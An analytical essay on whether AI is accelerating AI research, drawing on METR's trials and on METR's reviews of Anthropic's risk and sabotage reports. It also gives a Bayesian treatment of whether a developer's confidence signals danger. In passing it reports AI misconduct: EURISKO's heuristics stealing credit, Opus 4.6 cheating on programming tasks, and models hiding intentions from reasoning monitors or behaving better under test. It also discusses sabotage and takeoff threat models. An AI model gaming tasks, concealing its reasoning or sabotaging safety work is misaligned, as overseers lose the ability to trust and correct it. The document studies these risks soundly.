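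In February, METR (2026) reported on a later trial. Returning programmers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect. METR still thinks AI from late 2025 probably sped programmers up, because the trial had come to exclude many of the people and tasks that might benefit most. Programmers who rely on AI have little reason to enter a trial that may forbid it, so trials of this design become less informative as the tools improve.

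These trials are a reason to distrust the twelvefold figure, but they cannot explain it away. In the first trial, programmers believed they had taken 20% less time when they had taken 19% more, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a twelvefold gain to an eightfold one. Those programmers were also using much weaker models on a different kind of work. To get from eightfold to twofold, one has to assume either that Anthropic's staff misjudge their productivity far more than the programmers did, or that the rest of the company's work holds them back.

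Other reports of AI's benefits have similar weaknesses. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. wunan, a forum contributor, thought this very important but quoted a thread whose writer suspected the numbers were inflated. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

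In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial. If knowing about past errors lowers estimates that much, estimates from people who don't know about them are probably too high.

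### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions, the index and some supporting evidence, but they cannot trace how the full evidence led to those conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

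Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is serious because a public list of the most effective ways to automate AI research would probably increase the risk that METR was trying to assess. But outsiders can't tell a redaction that protects a useful technique from one that conceals a weakness in the case.

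It is unclear whether a finding of rapid progress would benefit Anthropic. It could attract investors to the public share sale the company was preparing for later in November, which might be the largest such sale ever, but it could also attract regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also urging the industry to slow down. METR depends on developers for access, and it said that criticising redactions could reduce its access in future. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but confirmation by a second group with similar access would make it considerably more credible.

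Even full publication would have left some questions open. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. This is a reason to treat the full range from 1.3 to 3 as plausible.

### How forecasters responded

The report, and the debate around it, led some forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and gave a probability of 35 to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had earlier given only a 4% chance to a speed-up like the one METR reported. One such miss is compatible with good judgement, since events given a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. It is still evidence in favour of forecasters who thought the speed-up more likely, with a likelihood ratio of ten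 for someone who had given it 40% over someone who had given it 4%.

According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her colleagues were more guarded about July's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says these models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold and agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

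When several people change their minds after reading the same report, their revisions are not separate evidence, because they all rely on the same index and interviews and on METR's judgement of the same unpublished records. If the baseline is wrong, all of their revisions lose support.

How much someone should revise a forecast also depends on what they already knew. thezvi was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who raised their forecast in response should change it less now, because the two estimates rely on much of the same data.

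Bayes' rule can show how large a reasonable revision might be. Suppose that before seeing METR's result, a reader gives a 30% probability to strong feedback, meaning that AI will contribute enough to research to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. If the reader thinks the result is four times as likely if feedback is strong as if it is weak, the odds of strong feedback rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%.

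That calculation assumes the measurement is sound. Suppose a sound measurement would show an acceleration 80% of the time if feedback is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, which gives the ratio of 4. Suppose also that a faulty measurement would show an acceleration 50% of the time, whether feedback is strong or weak. The reader's doubt about the measurement then changes the result as follows.

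| Chance the measurement is faulty | Likelihood ratio | Probability of strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 44% |
| 75% | 1.4 | 37% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

For example, with a 50% chance of a fault, an acceleration would appear with a probability of (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 65% under strong feedback and (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 35% under weak feedback, a ratio of about 1.9. The kind of fault also matters, because a baseline that is too low always pushes the answer upwards. If a faulty measurement would always show an acceleration, a 50% chance of a fault leaves the probability of strong feedback at only 39%.

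The ratio of 4 is open to dispute even if the measurement is perfect. A very useful assistant could double the pace of research once and then do little more, so a doubling is quite likely under weak feedback too. With a ratio of 2, the probability would rise from 30% to 46%. METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, training, experiments or data over the next 12 months, which is some reason to think better AI would keep adding speed, and so to use a higher ratio. But METR's view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

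The same uncertainty applies to extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. If the remaining tasks depend on judgement, automation could level off well before it is complete. Strong feedback is also only one condition for a rapid takeoff, so the probability of a takeoff should rise by less than the probability of strong feedback does.

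### A threshold at OpenAI

Evidence from a second company would help show whether the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. OpenAI has found that its model GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, covers fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching Critical would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

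By that definition, High describes the quality of the help, not how much faster the company's models improve. An excellent assistant may save an engineer hours a day while the company still waits for experiments. OpenAI's finding therefore supports METR's account of AI as a powerful assistant, but it is little independent evidence for the estimate of a doubled pace. The fivefold speed-up in the Critical definition can be compared more directly with METR's estimates, and it is well above even the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

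McCandlish says that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy in the weeks after METR's report. If that analysis uses the same index and the same unreleased models, agreement with METR would mostly confirm the arithmetic. Forecasts of how Anthropic's next models will score would be more informative, because outsiders could check them once those models were public. METR saw such forecasts during its assessment, but its public report omits them.

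## Is a developer's confidence that its system is harmless a sign of danger?

Some people who worry about AI, most prominently Yudkowsky, suspect that a developer's confidence in its own system is a bad sign. They think making a very capable AI safe is so difficult that anyone who understood the problem would have serious doubts, so a developer without doubts has probably not understood it. Most people treat that confidence as a good sign, because the builder knows the system best.

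### The argument from overconfidence

Yudkowsky apparently wrote one of the replies in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong discussion of an early self-modifying program. He argues that an AI can modify itself safely only if its developers have a precise theory of how its intelligence works. Developers who combine whatever seems to work may eventually produce something very powerful without knowing what it will do. Small risks also add up. If each of a million modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%.

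A developer who has thought about how its system could cause harm will know many ways it could fail and few ways to rule them out. That developer may still build the system, but is unlikely to call it harmless without strong reservations. A developer who has never considered the problem has no reservations, and is also less likely to have solved it. Confident claims that a system is harmless should therefore come disproportionately from developers whose systems are dangerous.

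Computer security offers some support for Yudkowsky's argument. When a programmer declares a large program free of serious flaws, a specialist can reject the claim without finding a flaw, because other programmers have said the same and nearly always been wrong. Even the richest software companies issue security fixes every month. But the specialist can point to thousands of past failures. Yudkowsky had to rely much more on theory, because when he developed his argument, nobody had built an AI capable enough to fail in the way he feared.

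Yudkowsky's one example was himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising that he had intended to build an AI that could have destroyed the world. He had no code ready to run, but he takes no comfort from that because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun" and to fire it. His story shows that an intelligent person can be confident about AI because they have missed the main problem. It does not show how common this is among people who build working systems, and he had not built one.

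The ordinary view also has some support, because builders see their systems fail every day and so often know better than anyone what those systems cannot do. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, says he is "not remotely worried" about machines that design ever more intelligent machines, and cites his many months of work on an AI algorithm. A participant in the EURISKO discussion made a similar point, citing a 2005 research paper in which some of the best people in the field needed a long and complicated algorithm to control a simulated monkey in a playroom of five by five squares. The participant therefore saw no reason to expect an AI to take over the world soon.

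Both were right about the systems they described, but they were judging that a system was too weak to do harm, which a builder can check fairly easily by watching it fail. An assurance that a powerful system will use its abilities well is much harder to check, and experience with weak systems doesn't help much. Builders also know mostly about present systems, so the monkey, though good evidence about AI in 2005, was poor evidence about AI twenty years later.

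Working on AI does not always make people calm about it. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers writes in *What about the Singularity?* that on some days the technologies he works with "scare the daylights out of" him. He imagines his laboratory building a human-level AI around noon one Friday, then going out to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He suggests it could think a million or more times faster than a person. At a million times human speed, the 69 hours until nine o'clock on Monday morning would equal almost 8,000 years of human thought.

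### A program that improved its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program in the LessWrong discussion. His earlier program, AM, tried to make discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what to explore next. Lenat explains in his paper *EURISKO* that AM apparently failed in the end because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. So in the early 1980s he wrote EURISKO, which treated heuristics as another field to explore and could in principle improve the rules that guided its own search.

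EURISKO reportedly designed good integrated circuits and a fleet that won a championship in the wargame Traveller. According to a participant in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, it also had a now familiar fault: some of its heuristics improved their standing by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. So even a weak program could learn to satisfy its measure of success without doing the work that its developer, Lenat, wanted.

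Yudkowsky has reportedly put the chance that EURISKO would set off an intelligence explosion at 5%, given what anyone knew when Lenat first ran it. No explosion occurred, but this is weak evidence that 5% was too high, because it favours an estimate of 0.1% over 5% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Later programs with far more computing power also fell far short, which is stronger evidence. EURISKO was probably never close, though it is hard to say how much of this someone could have worked out in advance.

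EURISKO shows a gap in the argument from overconfidence. Anyone who had called it harmless would have been right, even if they had never thought about self-improvement. Bad reasons for confidence do not make a system dangerous, because a developer who misunderstands safety may also fail to build anything powerful. Hall (2007) wrote in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build an AI that could keep improving itself had "met with consistent failure for half a century." As long as nearly every system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, almost all assurances will be true, including the careless ones. As systems become more capable, their safety depends more on the developer's care, and confidence without good reasons becomes more worrying.

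### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The best-known exchange on this subject took place in 2010, when Ben Goertzel was leading OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. People influenced by the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, had filled the comments on Goertzel's blog with warnings. Some said that creating such an AI without proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never seen a clear argument for this. He knew the institute well, since it had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and he had held the title of director of research there.

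Goertzel therefore reconstructed the argument himself, in a post that the technology-ethics institute IEET also published. In his version, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with values only roughly like ours could soon lose all respect for them. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", rapidly improving itself far beyond human control. Unless the AI's design is provably safe, the resulting system will probably not respect people's right to exist.

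He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values seemed robust to him because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong sense of the odds after that point. His main complaint was that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

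Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, without waiting for a proof, and developing a theory from studying how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build a limited AI to guard against the dangers.

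The argument from overconfidence largely doesn't apply to Goertzel, because he was not confident that advanced AI would be harmless. He accepted that it could wipe out humanity. He wanted to continue because he thought early systems would teach people what they needed to know, and because delay would also harm people, including those whom advanced AI might have cured. He and his critics disagreed mainly about who had to prove their case. They wanted proof of safety before anyone built a general AI, while he thought work should go on unless someone made a sound argument that it was dangerous.

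Much of this disagreement is about takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the mistakes of early systems, and Goertzel's plan is sensible. But if an early system could improve itself beyond control within days, an experiment meant to reveal the danger might cause it. Someone who gives rapid takeoff a substantial probability should therefore demand better reasons for a developer's confidence than someone who considers it nearly impossible.

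Confident warnings are open to the same objection as confident assurances. In the EURISKO discussion, a participant asked Yudkowsky to consider that he might be mistaken and that his warnings might do great harm. The participant argued that civilisation is fragile and needs better software to solve its problems, so frightening the best programmers away from ambitious work could destroy its chance of survival. Another writer, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute or anyone else convinced of the Scary Idea to state their probabilities and explain how they reached them, which is a reasonable request to make of either side.

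The dispute continued for years. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by agreeing that humanity was on a generally risky course. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) responded to Bostrom's argument that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps let only a few approved researchers develop it.

### What confidence does to the probability

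By Bayes' rule, confidence is evidence of danger only if developers express it more often when their systems are dangerous than when they are safe. The probability of danger before a developer speaks is an average of the probabilities after hearing confidence and after hearing doubt, weighted by how often each occurs. If confidence raises the probability, doubt must lower it. This leads to the absurd-sounding conclusion that anyone alarmed by a confident developer should be somewhat reassured by one who says its system might be dangerous.

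A simple model shows how a developer's confidence that its system is harmless can be a sign of danger. Suppose half of all developers are careful. Their systems are dangerous 5% of the time, and they express confidence in the safety of 20% of their dangerous systems and 80% of their safe ones. The other half are careless and always express confidence. An outsider cannot tell which developers are careful. How a confident statement should change the outsider's estimate of the danger then depends on how often careless developers' systems are dangerous.

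| | Careless systems dangerous 20% of the time | Careless systems dangerous 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before any statement | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Risk after hearing confidence | 11.9% | 23.2% |
| Risk after hearing doubt | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of confidence | 0.94 | 1.04 |

For the first column, the chance that a developer is confident and its system is dangerous is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 10.5%. The chance that a developer is confident is 88.5%, so the chance that a confident developer's system is dangerous is 10.5/88.5, or about 11.9%. If 40% of careless developers' systems are dangerous instead of 20%, that chance rises to 20.5/88.5, or about 23.2%.

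If a developer is careful, its confidence that its system is harmless suggests that it has found no serious problem, which lowers the estimated risk. But confidence also raises the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to 56%, which increases the estimated risk. Which effect is larger depends on how much more dangerous careless developers' systems are than careful developers'.

In the row for doubt, the risk stays at 17.4% however dangerous the careless developers' systems are, because only careful developers express doubt in this model. When the average risk is below 17.4%, hearing doubt therefore raises the estimated risk and hearing confidence lowers it. These effects reverse when the average rises above 17.4%, which happens once careless developers' systems are dangerous more than about 30% of the time.

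Doubt can therefore be evidence of safety, but only when an outsider is comparing developers without knowing which are careful. Once a developer is known to be careful, its doubt raises the estimated risk of its system from 5% to 17.4%, and its confidence lowers the estimate to 1.3%. If a careful developer was confident last month and has doubts today, the estimate should therefore go up. Finding the change reassuring because it shows humility would confuse the developer's character with the safety of its system.

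Expressions of doubt would also stop being reassuring if developers learned to exploit them. Suppose careless developers expressed doubt at random 23% of the time, as often as careful ones do. If 40% of careless developers' systems were dangerous, hearing doubt would then raise the estimated risk from 22.5% to 28.7%. Expressions of humility are easy to make, so they are unlikely to help outsiders identify careful developers for long.

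In both versions of the table, confidence changes the risk by less than one percentage point, because almost every developer in this model expresses it. Finding out whether the developer is careful changes it far more. A confident careful developer's system has a risk of 1.3%, compared with 20% or 40% for a careless developer's. An outsider who hears an assurance would learn more by asking what the developer would have said if its tests had gone badly than by arguing about whether confidence is good or bad in general.

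### The one developer that goes ahead

Selection can make confidence misleading even if every developer is careful and well-meaning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who could each take an action that affects everybody. All want what is best for everyone, but each acts on their own judgement. The action then happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item most and may therefore have paid too much.

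Suppose an AI project would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each of five developers estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error (standard deviation 1) and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Those that go ahead are sincere, and on average they estimate the project's value at about +0.5.

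The next table shows that the rule for combining judgements makes a very large difference. The table also includes a good project, with a true value of +1.

| The project goes ahead if | Harmful project (−1) | Good project (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| The only developer approves | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five developers approves | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Most of the five approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five approve | under 0.1% | 42% |
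| The average of their estimates is above zero | 1% | 99% |

The curse also changes what an outsider can infer from a decision to proceed. Suppose the project is as likely to be good as harmful. If only one developer considers it and goes ahead, that is evidence that the project is good, because a developer is about five times as likely to approve a good project as a harmful one. If five consider it and only one goes ahead, the same decision is alarming, because such a split is about 150 times as likely for a harmful project as for a good one. The confident developer may be just as careful in both cases, but in the second there are four unfavourable judgements to weigh against its own.

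An outsider rarely knows why the other four held back. They may have lacked money or staff, or expected less profit, in which case their inaction is weak evidence about safety. The ratio of 150 also depends on all five having equally good information. A developer with better evidence than the others could be right to disagree with them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give some weight to what the others would do. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not clearly support the principle. It also has a drawback, since the table shows that a good project goes ahead less than half the time if every developer has a veto. The case for conformity is therefore strongest when the possible harm is irreversible and much greater than the possible benefit.

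Rapid takeoff would make the problem worse, because if one system could escape everyone's control within weeks, the most optimistic developer would in effect decide for everybody. A commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) concluded that people who expect disaster need to publish an indisputable case for it, or some optimist will eventually go ahead. Another commenter replied that once people took an intelligence explosion seriously, pessimism would be the default and others would stop the optimists by force.

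### Choosing the safest-looking design

A similar bias can arise inside a single company. Suppose a developer considers five designs for a system, each with a true 10% risk of serious harm. Its risk estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the developer sensibly picks the design that looks safest, its estimate for that design will average about 6.5%. With 20 designs, the lowest estimate would average about 4.4%, even though each design's true risk would still be 10%.

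Even when every estimate is unbiased, the one chosen because it looks best tends to be too favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Something similar happens if a developer keeps adjusting a system until it passes a safety test. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from finding a version that happens to do well on that test.

The remedy is to move the estimate for the chosen design towards the average for all the designs, and to move it further if the estimates are unreliable. A developer could also re-evaluate the chosen design with new tests that played no part in the choice. An outsider can do neither without knowing how many alternatives the developer considered, and announcements of the final result usually omit this. A developer may therefore be overconfident even if it is honest and careful.

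### Racing and money

Competition affects which developers outsiders hear from. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that a project with no safety requirement is likely to finish before one that requires provable safety. If speed and care conflict in this way, careless developers will make up a larger share of the leaders than of the field as a whole. In the model above, where careless developers' systems are dangerous 20% of the time, a developer's confidence lowers the estimated risk if half of developers are careless, but would raise it if more than about 83% were.

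A race also gives careful developers a reason to proceed despite their doubts. A developer that puts the risk of its own system at 10% and a rival's at 20% may believe it makes the world safer by finishing first. Its decision to build is then weak evidence that it is confident in its system's safety. If two companies each believe this about the other, both will hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong about which is safer.

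Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* discusses a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who include wealth and the glory of invention among the reasons that researchers and investors keep developing AI. People with these incentives may call a system harmless without believing it, or may come to believe it because it suits them. An outsider who sees only the statement cannot tell which has happened, and the difference often does not matter for judging the system.

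A financial motive weakens an assurance but does not by itself turn it into a warning. Careful developers in the model are confident about 80% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so a confident statement from them lowers the risk from 5% to 1.3%. If commercial pressure makes them express confidence about 60% of dangerous systems, the ratio rises to 0.75 and the statement lowers the risk only to 3.8%. If the pressure makes them express confidence equally often about safe and dangerous systems, the ratio is 1 and the statement leaves the risk at 5%.

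The ratio exceeds 1 only if developers are confident more often when their systems are dangerous than when they are harmless. Carelessness can cause this, as the table showed. So can concealment, if developers with something to hide give more assurances than developers who see no need for them. The fact that a company profits from its product doesn't establish carelessness or concealment. It is a good reason to ignore the company's reassurance, but not to conclude that the system is dangerous.

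### Reasons in place of reassurance

Outsiders have less need to interpret a developer's confidence if they can examine the reasons for it. Suppose a developer says that its system cannot copy itself to other computers, and publishes the tests, the failures and enough detail for others to repeat the work. An outsider who understands this evidence as well as the developer does should judge the claim on the evidence alone, because the developer's confidence only summarises the same facts.

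Without access to EURISKO's code, outsiders could not tell whether the program was a dangerous idea, a harmless one or an exaggeration. Lenat never released the source code despite requests, and contributors to the LessWrong discussion knew of nobody who had reproduced his results. One contributor found it extremely difficult to believe that the program had worked as advertised. By one account, even Lenat credited himself with 60% of the winning fleet design and EURISKO with 40%. Decades later, someone found the code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, in public archives.

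A developer can publish the favourable tests and leave out the rest, so outsiders need to know which tests it planned and how many it ran. Publishing details may also help others build something dangerous. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky was apparently glad that the code for EURISKO remained unpublished, and Anthropic's redactions raised much the same question in METR's report. Giving independent examiners private access partly solves this, but outsiders then have to judge the examiners' confidence instead of the developer's.

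Sharing evidence also weakens the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, a harmful project went ahead 58% of the time when any of five developers could start it on their own judgement. If they pooled their estimates and acted on the average, it would go ahead about 1% of the time. Averaging helps because independent errors tend to cancel. But developers that use similar methods and tests are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely than one to start the project, but their agreement would provide no more evidence than one developer's estimate.

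Outsiders discount developers' warnings as well. A company that calls its own system dangerously capable is also advertising its capability, and it may hope for rules that would burden smaller rivals. These motives make warnings more common whether or not the danger is real, so they weaken warnings as evidence, just as the profit motive weakens assurances. But a critic who dismisses every warning as marketing and every assurance as self-interest learns nothing from what developers say. It is better to consider what a developer gives up. A company that delays a profitable product because of a warning gives stronger evidence of its sincerity than one that issues the warning with the product. Kuipers had no such product to sell, so his fears are harder to explain as marketing, though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

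### When to be reassured

A developer's confidence should reassure an outsider most when the developer could easily have expressed doubt instead. This is more likely if it has expressed doubts about earlier systems, delayed or withdrawn some of them, and said beforehand which results would change its mind. Its confidence is also more reassuring when it can test the claim, such as that a system cannot yet complete a certain kind of task. In the model, when a developer known to behave like this expresses confidence, the estimated risk from its system falls from 5% to 1.3%. That would still be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

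Confidence should cause alarm when it suggests that the developer doesn't understand the problem or is ignoring contrary evidence. For example, a developer might be certain that because earlier systems behaved well, a far more capable one will too. It might be unable to name any result that would worry it, or stay just as confident after its system failed an important test. A developer that goes ahead after several equally well-informed ones have declined for safety reasons also deserves suspicion, even if it is sincere. These signs matter more for a powerful system, because a weak system is likely to be harmless even if its developer is careless.

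In the remaining cases, an outsider should mostly ignore the statement. If a company would have called its system safe whatever its tests had found, the announcement should not change the outsider's estimate of the risk. The outsider then has to start from the average risk of comparable systems and look for evidence that was not selected by the company.

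## How have developers' assurances fared when checked?

In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

### The case for "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a catastrophe becomes plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in an important field, because progress could then be fast enough to upset the balance of power or leave people unable to control AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all such fields because it understands that one best. The report concludes that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of an entry-level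 researcher at the company and so was far from automating all of the company's research.

Most of the argument depends on the comparison with an entry-level researcher, for which Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public coding test | Solved about 21 of 45 |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
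| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year (low confidence) |

The two internal task sets no longer supported the conclusion. A score above 0.6 means that the test can't show that a model is worse than a researcher, though the model may still be worse. Anthropic acknowledged that the conclusion was getting harder to demonstrate with tests, and it relied mainly on the survey.

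### Sixteen employees

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought so, but three had originally answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

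According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never gave a negative answer. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one person who had not directly answered the question. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers, so the mistake went unnoticed in one external review before it was found in another.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look less capable, and their answers would have gone uncorrected.

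A more serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 20%, the published result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%, though only the second would support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the sample was small. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and a label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both issues minor. It was more concerned that people may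 not know how much AI can do for them, as its own trial with programmers had suggested.

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, though METR thought this was probably true. Second, Anthropic treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. But progress could speed up enormously before then, if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. The second objection matters most for a rapid takeoff. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with people still doing much of the work, strengthens it.

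METR agreed with the rating but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the published report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared further evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this useful but not sufficient.

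Anthropic's assurance was therefore probably true but poorly supported. A survey that can't distinguish 20% from 0.1% could produce the same assurance for a later model that was dangerous, so even if this assurance was correct, that is a weak reason to trust the next one made in the same way.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's assurances about sabotage, in which an AI uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim, mostly agreed with the other two,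 and accepted that the risk was very low.

That review also corrected a factual error. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. A model penalised in training for writing down such intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, but Anthropic might not have found it if nobody had asked.

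METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had stronger reservations. It was uncertain about the claim that the model very probably couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment missed. For example, METR found that it cheated in more than 10% of attempts at one set of long programming tasks.

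METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both of its 2026 reviews, then, METR relied partly on what had happened after the model's release. Developers don't have this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and it is weak evidence about sabotage, which could stay hidden for a long time. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the increase in risk as models become more capable.

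METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews, which counts in the company's favour. But the reviews were not independent of one another, because the same reviewer examined successive models from the same developer, and many arguments carried over from one report to the next.

The reviews also improved the assurances. METR raised six significant issues in an earlier version of its October review. The final version raised three, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in between. In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. Anyone who reads only the final documents will therefore overestimate how good the developer's reasoning was before the review. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and revised reports in March, so readers can compare them.

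### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against people's intentions. It raised this rating in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report, mainly on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| 24 July | System card for Opus 5 | Very low |
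| 14 August | Second risk report | Low |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Low |

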